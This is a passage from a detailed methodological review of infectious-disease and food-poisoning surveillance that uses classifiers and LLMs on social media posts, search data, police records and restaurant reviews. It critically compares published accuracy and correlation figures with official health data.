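Yeste and Rosso then corrected the counts with a single set of error rates for both types of text, which overstated the differences between manifestos and news by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9. The true share of sentences expressing concern for others was 10.2 percentage points higher in manifestos than in news, but the Rogan–Gladen method (which they call an adjusted count) estimated a difference of 30.4 points. A single correction could not suit both types of text because the classifier wrongly flagged 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that lacked this value but only 2.8% of the news sentences that lacked it.

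Health surveillance could have the same problem when comparing regions, age groups or platforms. If people in one city share more news about flu than people in another, applying the same correction to both will make the first city appear to have more flu. Measuring error rates in each group could solve this, but it takes many labels. When Yeste and Rosso did this, the estimates became too noisy to detect any of the nine significant differences between manifestos and news.

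Applying PPI within each group worked better. With about 58 labelled documents per language, it detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for the uncorrected counts. The improvement was smaller with about 22 documents per language, and with about six, PPI did worse than the uncorrected counts. Each document contained many sentences, so a team working with short posts would need far more than 22 posts per region.

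### Corrected counts from police records

Two studies of police records show how these corrections change real counts. The studies don't involve social media, but they also use software to find rare health information in text that people wrote for another purpose.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, searched 2,977 British police incident logs for signs of four problems. They split long logs into segments, had people review 250 of the segments, and used the results to correct the counts.

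| Problem | LLM's share of incidents | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The LLM overcounted every problem. It tended, for example, to label anyone staying in a hotel or a hospital as possibly homeless. The correction is clearly an improvement, but the intervals are probably too narrow. The reviewers could see the LLM's label when they judged whether it was right, so they may have been inclined to accept it. The sample also contained only 40 segments in which the LLM had flagged no problem at all. Most of the segments used to estimate how often it missed mental illness had been included because it had flagged something else, such as drug use. If mental illness is more common in such segments,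 the corrected figure of 22.9% is too high.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, looked for pregnant people in 5,018,079 Texas crash reports. A keyword search found 6,840 candidates, and a classifier confirmed 5,333 of them. People then labelled a sample without seeing the classifier's answers. Compared with their labels, the classifier had a recall of 0.999 and a specificity of 1.000 among the candidates.

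Rafe and Das applied the Rogan–Gladen correction only to the candidates found by keyword, about 78% of which actually mentioned a pregnancy. Across all the reports, only about one in a thousand did, so even a specificity of 99.9% would produce about 5,000 false positives, nearly as many as there were real cases, and a tiny error in the specificity would badly distort the estimate. To estimate how many cases the keywords had missed, they ran the classifier on 499,306 of the other reports, had people check the ones it flagged, and scaled up the result. Their final estimate was 5,467 crashes (95% interval 5,306 to 5,577). They also allowed for the possibility that specificity was slightly below 1.

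A surveillance team can use the same approach by correcting the count within its keyword matches and estimating the missed posts separately. It can expect a much wider interval, because police officers nearly always write "pregnant" or "pregnancy", whereas a search for "flu" can miss people who are ill and match many posts about the news.

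## Checking the signal against official health data

Even if a team sorts posts almost perfectly and corrects its counts, the results can give a misleading picture of illness, because the number of self-reports also depends on who uses the platform, whether they choose to mention being ill, and what is in the news. The team has to compare its index with official health data to find out whether it follows illness.

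### Why accurate sorting is not enough

On 2 October 2020, US President Donald Trump announced on Twitter that he had tested positive for COVID-19. Xie and colleagues counted 1,495 tweets that day in which people reported their own infections, and they attribute this peak to his announcement. A second peak, of 973 tweets on 21 November, came mostly from users who mentioned their infections while discussing the US election. Some of these tweets were probably false positives. But if the announcement prompted infected people to post, even a perfect classifier would have shown a peak, although infections had not suddenly jumped.

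The people who post are also a poor sample of the people who fall ill. Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013), in *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*, point out that older people and young children are the most susceptible to influenza but tend not to use Twitter. Like Salathé and Mohanty, they argue that this may not matter much for general trends. That is plausible when an illness spreads through all age groups at the same time, but an outbreak in nursing homes might barely change the index.

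### What went wrong with Google Flu Trends

The best-known failure in this field, Google Flu Trends, used web searches rather than posts. Launched in November 2008, it estimated the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness (ILI). In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) presented it as a way to detect epidemics earlier. Google compared the 50 million most common searches with several years of the CDC's clinic data and kept the 45 that matched best.

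When so many search terms are compared with flu data, some will match by accident. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) describe the first version of Google Flu Trends as "part flu detector, part winter detector". They note that its developers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which are also more common in winter.

*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google Flu Trends estimates with ten seasons of clinic data. The table shows the national results. R² is the square of the correlation, and excess illness means visits above the usual level for the time of year.

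| Period | R² with clinic data | Google's estimate of excess illness, relative to clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (original version) | 0.91 | 3% |
| Autumn 2009 (updated version) | 0.98 | 74% |
| 2012–13 season (updated version) | 0.90 | 268% |

Google Flu Trends almost completely missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, yet its correlation with the clinic data was excellent. In 2012–13, it put the start of the epidemic eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late, again with a high correlation. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so an index that is always a thirtieth of the true figure still has a correlation of 1. Olson and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing when an epidemic starts, when it peaks and how large it is.

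Google's overestimates of influenza are harder to explain because the company never published its list of searches. News coverage probably led healthy people to search for flu in 2012–13, but Lazer and colleagues found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and earlier flu scares had not had this effect. They suspect Google's changes to its search engine. In 2011, it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for "fever" or "cough". Both changes could have increased searches about flu even if flu itself had not increased. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders could not test it directly.

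Google's estimates of current ILI were also less accurate than a very simple prediction from older CDC figures and the time of year. Lazer and colleagues found that this prediction had an average error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Google. Combining the two sources reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain some useful information.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, defend the system by arguing that the fair comparison is with the incomplete clinic figures CDC had at the time, not the final ones. Google still did worse on this test. Even excluding the 2012–13 season, when its estimates were far off, its mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of CDC's first figures. However, CDC's figures came out six days after the week ended, while Google's were available almost immediately.

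Kandula and Shaman then corrected each Google estimate using the previous three weeks of clinic data and searches. The correction reduced the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and made the estimates more accurate than CDC's first figures. Adding the corrected estimates to forecasts for the next one to four weeks improved accuracy in all but two regions. Google Flu Trends, which Google ended in 2015, was therefore unreliable on its own but could have been a useful supplement to clinic data.

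### How to compare an index with clinic data

A team first has to choose what to compare its index with. ILI visits are a natural choice for posts about fever and coughing, but many viruses other than influenza cause the same symptoms. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) therefore compared Google's estimates with laboratory results as well as ILI visits. The estimates correlated strongly with ILI visits but less strongly with positive influenza tests, according to a summary in *OMG U got flu?* (Collier, Son and Nguyen, 2011).

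Official data also contain errors. People may be quicker to see a doctor during a news scare, so visits can rise along with posts. US states counted COVID-19 cases differently and reported them 3 to 21 days late, according to *Towards using Tweet sentiment for infectious disease detection*. Comparing an index with two official sources makes it easier to tell which of the three is wrong.

Next, the team should check whether the two series are correlated beyond their shared seasonal pattern. In a hypothetical example, clinic visits for influenza-like illness and posts about hot chocolate both rise as winter approaches.

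| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILI visits (%) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Hot chocolate posts (per 10,000) | 10 | 14 | 16 | 22 | 24 | 30 |

The correlation between ILI visits and hot chocolate posts is 0.96. A common remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the week before. ILI visits rose by 0.6, 1.4, 0.4, 1.4 and 0.4 points, and hot chocolate posts by 4, 2, 6, 2 and 6. The correlation between these changes is −0.97, because the posts rose least in the weeks when illness rose most. Differencing also magnifies random variation, so even a good index will usually have a lower correlation afterwards.

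Even a correlation that remains after differencing does not prove that the posts are about illness. *Detecting influenza outbreaks by analyzing Twitter messages* (2010) found that the phrase "flu shot" correlated with flu rates at above 0.90, but warned against monitoring it because a vaccination campaign could cause a surge in its use at any time.

To check whether the index leads the clinic figures, the analyst compares each week's index with the clinic figure from one week later, two weeks later, and so on. If the correlation is highest at a lag of one week, the index probably leads by about a week. *Community-Driven, Text Message–Based COVID-19 Surveillance System, Los Angeles County, California, USA, 2020–2024* points out that weekly figures can't reveal a lead shorter than a week. An index that doesn't lead can still be useful. If posts and clinic visits rise in the same week and the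 clinic report comes out ten days later, the index gives several days' notice.

The comparison should cover several seasons, because the weeks of one epidemic are not independent. A high week usually follows another high week, so 40 weeks of data may contain only one rise and one fall. The seasons should include a mild one and one with heavy news coverage. The team should also stop changing its classifier and search terms before at least one of the seasons begins.

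Finally, the index has to beat a simple baseline, such as assuming that this week's ILI will equal the latest official figure. The team should save each official figure as first published, because an analyst working in real time would not have had the revised one. Tweets can pass this kind of test. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) cites 2014 work by Paul and colleagues in which tweets reduced the error of one-week-ahead influenza forecasts by about 30%.

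### Early work on tweets about influenza

Collier and colleagues were among the first to separate self-reports from other tweets about flu. They labelled 5,283 tweets for reports that the user had influenza and for four kinds of protective behaviour, such as avoiding crowds. They ran their classifiers on tweets from November 2009 to February 2010 and compared 12 weekly counts with US laboratory cases of H1N1 influenza. Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the weeks from lowest to highest, was 0.66 for self-reports and 0.68 for three of the protective behaviours combined.

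These results depend almost entirely on the end of the pandemic's autumn wave. Laboratory cases fell from 2,715 to 480 in the first five weeks, then stayed between 251 and 317. In those last seven weeks, the correlation between cases and self-reports was −0.65. This negative correlation could easily be chance, because the classifier found only 20 to 35 self-reports a week, but the tweets tracked only the one large decline. Collier and colleagues say they found no evidence of early warning, but their data could hardly have provided any because they contained no substantial rise in cases.

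In *Separating Fact from Fear*, Lamb, Paul and Dredze (2013) of Johns Hopkins University also separated tweets that reported an infection, in the user or anyone else, from tweets that expressed concern about flu. Of their 11,990 labelled tweets, 47% expressed concern. The table shows how the weekly counts correlated with CDC's ILI data in the pandemic season and in a mild season.

| What they counted | 2009–10 | 2011–12 |
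|---|---|---|
| Tweets with flu keywords | 0.977 | 0.660 |
| All tweets about flu | 0.983 | 0.725 |
| Tweets reporting an infection | 0.990 | 0.799 |
| Tweets reporting the author's own infection | 0.975 | 0.666 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.993 | 0.883 |

The 2009–10 pandemic was so large that every method seemed to perform very well, so that season is a poor test of whether a classifier helps. In the mild 2011–12 season, removing expressions of concern clearly improved the correlation. Counting only the author's own infections made it worse, and Lamb and colleagues could not say why. This restriction may have removed parents' tweets about sick children, who rarely tweet themselves. It also introduced errors from another classifier. Google Flu Trends did best in both seasons, although it overestimated flu by more than 50% in 2011–12.

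The classifier reduced the effect of news on the infection count but didn't remove it. On 11 June 2009, the day WHO declared a pandemic, tweets expressing concern rose by 282% and tweets reporting an infection rose by 53%, although actual infections can't rise by half overnight.

The same group, Broniatowski and colleagues, then set up a system before the 2012–13 season began, which is a much better test than analysing old data. Its infection count had a correlation of 0.93 with CDC's figures, compared with 0.75 for the keyword count. In the 13 weeks when flu changed most, the infection count moved in the right direction 11 times and the keyword count only six. New York City's health department ran its own comparison with emergency visits, without showing the researchers its data, and found correlations of 0.88 for the infection count and 0.72 for the keyword count.

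Keyword tweets surged after a CDC press release in December and an April press conference about bird flu, while the infection count rose only slightly or not at all. The infection count largely avoided these surges even though the final classifier had a precision of only 0.74.

The advantage of infection tweets over keywords was less certain after the researchers differenced the series twice to remove the seasonal trend. The correlations were then 0.82 for infection tweets and 0.78 for keywords, a gap that could be due to chance. They also found that the tweets neither led nor lagged CDC's data, though the tweets were available up to two weeks sooner.

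### The Weibo influenza study

In *Real-Time Influenza Surveillance Using DeepSeek-Augmented BERT Classification on Chinese Social Media*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to label some posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, and trained a smaller, cheaper model on those labels. They started with 389,959 posts from Guangdong province, dated 10 February to 14 December 2025, that contained words for influenza, its symptoms or its treatment. Removing duplicates, bots, institutional accounts, advertisements and news left 99,158 posts.

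DeepSeek-Chat, an LLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek, labelled a random 2,500 of these. The prompt told it to look for evidence of ILI, such as a diagnosis, a positive test, an antiviral drug, a fever or a typical set of symptoms. A current fever was enough, so a positive label does not mean confirmed influenza. Five exclusions overrode any evidence:

- The ill person was not the author or an immediate family member.
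- The post was not about a current illness.
- The wording was figurative, as in "so handsome it gives me a fever".
- The post was only about vaccines, stocking up on medicine, news or worry.
- The symptoms clearly had another cause, such as COVID-19, an ordinary cold or period pain.

This is a good labelling rule that covers most of the common causes of misclassification. It accepts posts about family members, so some of the posts counted are not self-reports, although the article calls them that.

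The researchers trained a Chinese version of RoBERTa on the oldest 1,750 labelled posts, used the next 375 to choose the best version and tested it on the newest 375. The model had an accuracy of 85.1% and an F1 score of 0.80, which implies a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.81. It flagged 29,779 of all 99,158 posts (30%).

They also sorted the test posts into types by hand and compared the model with a list of keywords.

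| Type of post | Posts | Correct with keywords | Correct with the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ILI symptoms | 125 | 82 | 104 |
| General observation | 124 | 76 | 101 |
| Advertisement or irrelevant | 40 | 28 | 40 |
| Sentiment mismatch | 16 | 12 | 13 |
| Sarcasm or joke | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Health anxiety | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| Other | 45 | 34 | 45 |

The trained model was better on every type. Most of its 56 errors involved general observations (23) or real symptoms (21). But it misclassified five of the 11 anxious posts, the kind most likely to multiply during a news scare. Eleven posts are too few to estimate an error rate, so a team building a similar system should collect more anxious posts.

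### How good were the Weibo labels?

The F1 score of 0.80 measures agreement with DeepSeek's labels rather than with human judgment. Two people checked DeepSeek's labels on 200 posts and settled their disagreements by discussion. DeepSeek matched their final labels on 91.5% of the posts, with a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 0.914. The abstract seems to present a kappa of 0.846 as DeepSeek's agreement with the experts, but the published counts give a kappa of 0.80. The higher figure probably measures how well the two people agreed with each other.

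The researchers had also adjusted the prompt on these same 200 posts, which they acknowledge probably inflates the results. Even if DeepSeek did equally well on other posts, it would disagree with people on 8.5% of them, and the trained model disagreed with DeepSeek on 14.9%. If these were all different posts, the trained model would agree with people on only about 77%. If it had corrected every one of DeepSeek's mistakes, it would agree on about 94%. The true figure is probably in between, and the researchers could have measured it by labelling the 375 test posts by hand under the same rule.

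The hand-sorted types also suggest that some test labels were wrong. DeepSeek labeled 139 of the test posts positive, but the researchers found real symptoms in only 125, so at least 14 of the positive labels were wrong by the researchers' own reading. In one case, the trained model was scored as correct for flagging a post that they had classed as sarcasm or a joke.

### Did the Weibo index lead by a week?

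Chen and colleagues compared their index with the weekly percentage of ILI visits at Guangdong's monitoring hospitals and clinics. The table shows the correlations and their 95% confidence intervals.

| Weeks by which clinic data come later | Trained model | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.523 (0.268 to 0.710) | 0.481 (0.215 to 0.681) |
| 1 | 0.446 (0.169 to 0.658) | 0.406 (0.120 to 0.630) |
| 2 | 0.274 (−0.033 to 0.534) | 0.298 (−0.006 to 0.552) |
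| 3 | 0.107 (−0.208 to 0.401) | 0.234 (−0.080 to 0.505) |

The difference between 0.523 and 0.481 is far too small to show that the trained model produced a better index. Overlapping intervals alone are not enough to establish this, because both indices use the same weeks and chance may affect them in the same way. But even if the two indices had a correlation of 0.95 with each other, the difference would be only about one standard error. The trained model classified individual posts far more accurately than keywords did (85.1% against 64.5%), but this made no measurable difference to the signal.

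The article says that the researchers differenced both series before correlating them. However, its confidence intervals match a calculation with 44 weekly values, and differencing 44 weeks leaves only 43. Either the researchers entered the wrong number of weeks, which hardly matters, or they correlated the original series, and the correlations still include the winter rise that both series share.

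Dividing each week's flagged posts by the number of posts collected that week, rather than by all posts on Weibo, may also have weakened the index. If an outbreak doubled both the reports of illness and the other posts about flu, the index would not change. A burst of news posts that got past the filters would lower it.

The evidence for a one-week lead is that the Weibo series began to rise steeply in week 44 and peaked in week 48, each one week before the clinic data. Both differences come from the same epidemic, so they do not independently confirm each other, and one week is the smallest difference that weekly data can show. The correlations do not support a lead, because they were highest between the same weeks of the two series.

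An analyst could not have seen the week 44 turn as it happened. The researchers smoothed each series over seven weeks, so the smoothed value for week 44 depends on posts up to week 47. DeepSeek also labelled the training posts in December 2025 and early January 2026, when the clinic data had already peaked or were about to. The index might still have been early, since official reports take one to two weeks to appear. Showing this would have required running the system live and comparing it with the latest available clinic figure. The researchers compared it only with keywords and a simpler classifier, neither of which used past clinic data.

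Chen and colleagues argue that their method addresses the main weakness of Google Flu Trends because it looks for posts in which people describe symptoms and rejects those that share news or express worry. Broniatowski and colleagues' results support this idea, but the Weibo article does not test how the index behaves during a news surge. It also reports that accuracy stayed between 83.5% and 85.3% for classifier thresholds from 0.30 to 0.70. The choice of threshold within this range therefore seems to matter little, but accuracy was measured against DeepSeek's labels.

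They acknowledge most of the other limits. They call the work a feasibility study of one season, one province and one platform, and say that nobody should use the index operationally without further validation. They note that all the test posts came from the height of the epidemic, and that 37.1% of them were positive, compared with 24.8% of the training posts. The version of DeepSeek they used is no longer available under the same name, so nobody can repeat the labelling exactly. They call for tests on independently labelled posts from other seasons and places, with the rules for raising an alert fixed in advance. They nevertheless conclude that the system detected the epidemic's turning points about a week early, which one epidemic is not enough to establish.

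### Other recent comparisons

In *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence*, Asplin, Fyles and colleagues (2025) found that Google searches in England came too late to warn of rising symptoms. They compared searches in the winter of 2023–24 with a survey that asked people in the community about their symptoms. Searches for some symptoms followed the survey well, with the correlation between growth rates reaching 0.81 for sore throat. But searches generally lagged behind symptoms, by about five days for cough and 12 for shortness of breath. The lag for fever was about three days, which was small enough to be due to chance.

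The survey included people who never see a doctor, so it measures illness in the community better than clinic data does. Searches may still give earlier warning than clinic data, because a search made five days after a cough begins may come before a doctor's visit or the report of that visit. People may also post sooner or later than they search. But the lag is a good reason not to assume that online activity comes first.

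Wu, Tanim and colleagues (2025), in *A deep learning approach for enhancing pandemic prediction*, tested whether data from X improved forecasts of COVID-19 in South Carolina's 46 counties. Their model already used past cases and deaths, and adding the mood of posts on X brought a mild to moderate improvement. This is weak evidence about self-reports, because the researchers measured whether posts were positive or negative, not whether the people posting were ill. The study does show why a baseline matters, since an index can correlate fairly well with illness and still add little to what an agency already knows from last week's cases.

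Asking people directly avoids some of these problems. Los Angeles County did this by text message from 2020 to 2024, and the results tracked those of three other surveillance systems with no apparent lag. People still chose whether to reply, but the county could ask everyone the same question and did not need to infer who was ill with a classifier.

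## Deciding which public health uses the errors allow

A classifier with 27% precision can be good enough to select posts for staff to read but far too imprecise to trigger any action by itself. An agency therefore has to decide how it will use the output before deciding how many errors to accept.

| Use | Costlier error | Who bears the cost | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background awareness | A false rise or a falsely reassuring flat line | Staff, who attend to the wrong problem | A recent test of precision and recall, and some months alongside official data |
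| Alert that a person checks | Usually a miss | People who fall ill in an outbreak nobody noticed | A live trial that counts hours of reading and outbreaks found |
| Published estimate | Bias in either direction | Anyone who plans services or behaviour around the figure | A corrected figure with an interval, checked over several seasons |
| Automatic action | Usually a false positive | The person or business affected | Almost no false positives in a live trial, and a quick way to appeal |

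When an agency uses the index for background awareness, staff read it alongside clinic data and laboratory results, so a week of inaccurate values does limited harm. The harm from a missed alert depends on the agency's other data sources. If emergency departments would report the same outbreak two days later, a missed alert delays detection by two days, but the agency may miss the outbreak entirely if posts are its only source.

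A published estimate needs stronger evidence because readers can't check the posts behind it. The Weibo index, for example, covered one season in one province, which is too little to support a published influenza rate.

Automatic actions vary in how much harm they can do. A reply telling someone how to report food poisoning is only a nuisance if the person isn't ill, but a public warning about a restaurant could drive away customers. Harris's *LLMs in Public Health* describes a test at the UK Health Security Agency in which LLMs sorted fictional contact-tracing forms, modelled on those from the 2022 mpox outbreak, by type of contact. The best F1 score was 53% with instructions alone and nearly 80% with ten worked examples. A model like that could help a contact tracer who also reads the form, but it shouldn't decide by itself which people to isolate.

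### How much staff have to read

For each true report, staff read an average of 1 divided by the precision in flagged posts. In the ordinary week of the earlier flu example, precision was 27%, so they would read 3.7 posts per true report. The classifier flagged 6,700 posts that week, which would take 112 hours to read at one minute each, or about three full-time staff. In the week of the actor's illness, it flagged 11,600 posts, or 6.4 per true report, and the agency would need five people.

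An agency with too few readers misses true reports. One person working 37.5 hours can read 2,250 posts, a third of the total in an ordinary week. If they pick posts at random, they find about 600 of the 2,000 self-reports, so the whole system's recall falls from 90% to 30%. Reading the posts with the highest probabilities first should find more.

Readers also miss some of the true reports that the classifier flags. If they recognise 95% of them, the classifier's recall of 90% falls to 86% overall. Readers who reject most posts may also start rejecting too quickly, which a supervisor can test for by adding known true reports to the queue. An agency that only needs a count can avoid most of the reading by labelling a sample of the flagged posts.

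### Restaurant reviews in New York

During an outbreak investigation, New York City's health department noticed that diners had described illnesses on the review site Yelp without reporting them to the city. The department then ran a trial with Columbia University and Yelp from July 2012 to March 2013, described in *Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases* (Harrison, Jorder and colleagues, 2014).

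The software scored each of about 294,000 reviews from 0 to 1 on three criteria: words such as "vomit" in a suitable context, two or more people being ill, and a gap of at least ten hours between the meal and the illness. An epidemiologist read the 893 reviews whose scores averaged at least 0.5. Of these, 499 (56%) described plausible food poisoning. The false positives included "I didn't get sick at all after my meal".

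The department found that 468 of these reviews described a recent illness or gave no date. Of those, 129 met its criteria for further investigation, in most cases because at least two people had been ill. Staff asked these reviewers for a telephone interview, and 27 agreed. The interviews led to three previously unreported outbreaks with 16 illnesses. Staff had read about 300 reviews for each outbreak found. That was a manageable 23 reviews a week, but they also had to send messages, conduct interviews and arrange inspections.

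The evidence for the three outbreaks is good but incomplete. In one, seven of nine people who had eaten together fell ill, and the likely source was a salad. Inspectors found food-handling violations at all three restaurants, but the department had no laboratory results and never identified the germs or toxins responsible. The department was also slow to reach people, taking a median of eight days after a review to request an interview.

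The software probably missed some outbreaks because its criteria were narrow. The ten-hour rule lowered the scores for illnesses caused by fast-acting toxins. The department also set aside 339 reviews in which only one person was ill, although staff looked for several such reviews of the same restaurant within a week. According to Scientific American, the system missed posts that misspelled "diarrhea". Harrison and colleagues give no estimate of recall.

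Only 15 of the 468 recent complaints (3%) had also reached the city through 311, its telephone and online service for non-emergencies. CDC's *This restaurant made me sick!* concludes that different populations probably use the two systems. Many diners may also never have heard of 311. When the department told 290 other reviewers about the service, 32 replied, and 25 of them said they hadn't known about it or would remember it in future. Advertising 311 might therefore bring in some of the same complaints with less work.

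Yelp was a small but useful addition to the city's outbreak detection. The system kept running after the trial and found 8,523 complaints and ten outbreaks in all, according to the study that Scientific American quotes. At the quoted rate of about 1,500 complaints a year, this is fewer than two outbreaks a year, while the city was finding about 30 a year from all its complaints.

### The same department tries Twitter

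In November 2016, the department began screening tweets as well. *Evaluating Twitter for Foodborne Illness Outbreak Detection in New York City* (Devinney, Bekbay and colleagues, 2018) covers the first ten months. An epidemiologist read every tweet that scored at least 0.5 and sent a survey link to people who seemed to have had food poisoning in the city.

| | Yelp trial | Twitter trial |
|---|---|---|
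| Items that staff read | 893 | 12,015 |
| Apparent food poisoning | 499 (56%) | 2,288 (19%) |
| Items read per report | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Telephone interviews | 27 | 10 |
| Items read per interview | 33 | 1,200 |
| Result | Three outbreaks | Two restaurants with multiple complaints |

The lower precision meant the Twitter trial took about three times as much work per report, but the larger problem was that few people responded to follow-up. Staff sent 1,778 survey links and got 27 completed surveys (1.5%). Without a reply, the department could do little with even a correctly classified tweet, because someone who tweets "never eating out again, been up all night" may not name a restaurant, whereas a Yelp review is always attached to one.

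The surveys confirmed 20 complaints about New York restaurants, about one for every 600 tweets, and none of the 20 had come in through 311 or Yelp. The surveys also helped identify two restaurants with several complaints in 30 days, but Devinney and colleagues do not say whether either had an outbreak. *Health Department Use of Social Media to Identify Foodborne Illness* (Harris, Mansour and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar but smaller effort in Chicago, where staff responded to 270 tweets in ten months.

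It is unclear how much New York still uses posts. In May 2026, the NYC Health Department's *Tracking food poisoning outbreaks in NYC restaurants* described investigations that begin with 311 complaints and continue with interviews and a kitchen visit, but did not mention reviews or tweets.

Interviews and inspections matter because people often blame the wrong meal, so even a classifier that labels every review correctly can point to the wrong restaurant. *Machine-learned epidemiology* tested a system that used web searches and location data to find restaurants whose visitors later searched for symptoms of food poisoning. In 38% of cases, the restaurant potentially responsible was not the last one the person had visited. An agency can test its alerts through inspections, as the study did in two cities. Inspectors there were 3.1 times as likely to judge a restaurant unsafe if the system had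 picked it out than if existing methods had. The system did not rely on posts, so its accuracy can't be assumed for systems that do.

### UKHSA's test of LLMs on reviews

The UK Health Security Agency is interested in online reviews because only about 10% of people in the UK with a gastrointestinal illness see a doctor. In *Review GIDE*, Laurence, Harris and colleagues (2025) tested seven LLMs that anyone can download. They selected Yelp reviews containing words linked to gastrointestinal illness, which made up less than 1% of all reviews. People labelled 3,069 of the selected reviews using rules written by the agency's epidemiologists.

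Mistral-Large, the best model for finding illness, had a precision of 0.885 and a recall of 0.949. At that precision, staff would read only 1.1 flagged reviews for each one that described illness. But about 38% of the reviews in the sample described illness, and with the same error rates, precision would fall to about 0.40 if only 5% did. The recall also doesn't count reviews that described illness without using the keywords.

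F1 scores differed by 10.6 percentage points between Mistral-Large's best and worst combinations of prompt and examples, and by 12.9 points between Llama 3.3's. An agency that writes one plausible prompt and doesn't test it could easily get much worse results than those published.

The models also listed the symptoms and foods in each review, which could help investigators more than a yes-or-no label. The best F1 scores were above 0.90 for both tasks. However, the labels covered only ingredients that the review named, so they wouldn't link a dish to raw egg unless the reviewer mentioned egg. Laurence and colleagues consider this the weakest part of their method.

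They also checked whether the software misread some groups more often. Accuracy was 91.2% for reviews with conventional spelling and 91.3% for those with slang or unusual spelling. Swapping words such as "he" and "she", or "wife" and "girlfriend", changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. These results are reassuring about those features, but with samples of this size, the tests could have missed a difference of about two points between the spelling groups. Groups with similar accuracy can also have different rates of missed reports. The tests did not cover other languages, dialects or age groups.

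The reviewers may be a larger source of bias. People with higher incomes spend more on restaurant and takeaway food, so reviews may over-represent their illnesses even if the software classifies every review correctly.

UKHSA's *AI could help detect and investigate foodborne illness outbreaks* (March 2025) states that the agency needs to do further work before using the method routinely, and that access to real-time data is a particular obstacle. The study used a fixed set of reviews that Yelp had released for research, so it could not show whether the method would have found an outbreak in time.

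### Europe's epitweetr

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) built epitweetr to look for new threats across many diseases. The tool counted tweets that matched keywords for 70 topics, whether or not they were self-reports. It compared each country's count with the previous seven days and emailed staff when a count was unusually high.

Espinosa, Wijermans and colleagues (2022) evaluated Epitweetr from 19 October to 30 November 2020. It produced 11,313 alerts, or about 365 per working day. Staff glanced at the topic, place and most frequent words of each alert and chose 448 to investigate. An official source confirmed 334 of these (74.6%) as real events. Staff therefore screened about 34 alerts for each confirmed event, although glancing at an alert email takes less time than investigating it.

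The article reports a precision of 3.0% for all alerts, counting the 10,865 uninvestigated alerts as false. Some may have been real, so 3.0% is a minimum. Staff were also most likely to discard an event by mistake during the brief first look, and nobody measured how often they did.

Other staff monitored Twitter by hand during the same weeks. The table shows how many events each method found.

| | Only by hand | Only epitweetr | Both |
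|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 94 | 24 | 39 |
| Everything else | 26 | 161 | 110 |
| Total | 120 | 185 | 149 |

Epitweetr found 91% of the non-COVID events in the table but only 40% of the COVID-19 events. The true figure for COVID-19 may be lower, because the article elsewhere classes 15 of epitweetr's 63 COVID-19 signals as false. Espinosa and colleagues attribute the low COVID-19 figure to a search that was too general for such a popular topic. If a country produces many thousands of tweets about COVID-19 a day, a few dozen about an outbreak in one town will hardly change the total. An agency could therefore find that a tool like this works worst on the disease it is most concerned about at the time.

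The published sensitivity figures of 78.6% for epitweetr and 47.9% for manual monitoring include false signals. Of the confirmed events, epitweetr found 74% and manual monitoring found 59%. These percentages still leave out events that both methods missed, and they count some events more than once. Without duplicates, the two methods had only 16 events in common. Staff confirmed those events a median of 48.6 hours earlier with epitweetr, which is a useful lead but is based on a small sample.

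Location was the weakest part of Epitweetr's output, with the correct country assigned to only 30.1% of 1,200 tweets. Epitweetr sometimes mistook the word "real" for Ciudad Real in Spain, and it failed to recognise some country names. A person reading an alert can correct such mistakes, but a map generated from the same data would be badly wrong.

Espinosa and colleagues recommend using epitweetr with other sources, and ECDC never intended it to be used alone. ECDC's *Data privacy statement* (2021) on social media monitoring rules out using people's data for automated decisions or profiling. ECDC's *epitweetr tool* describes a page for finding, anonymising and deleting stored tweets, so that staff could respond to people's requests to have their data removed.

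Epitweetr depended on free data from Twitter. *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research* (Hendrix, 2023) reported that the company gave only a week's notice that free access would end. ECDC has since replaced epitweetr with episomer, which collects posts from Bluesky, so the 2020 evaluation is only a rough guide to how the new tool performs.

### Small outbreaks of conjunctivitis

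Counting posts can't reveal an outbreak that only two or three people mention. In *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics*, Deiner and colleagues (2025) tried to find such outbreaks from the content of individual posts about conjunctivitis (pink eye). They asked seven LLMs to estimate how likely each post was to describe an outbreak involving several people, as well as the outbreak's size, severity and type.

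The first test used 1,152 synthetic posts, which a program had assembled from stock phrases, so the correct answers were known. GPT-4's outbreak probabilities correlated at 0.73 with the preset ones. But they were off by an average of 16.6 percentage points in the study's measure of calibration, so an agency shouldn't read "70%" as a 70% chance of an outbreak. In a separate test, putting the post before the instructions instead of after them lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.63.

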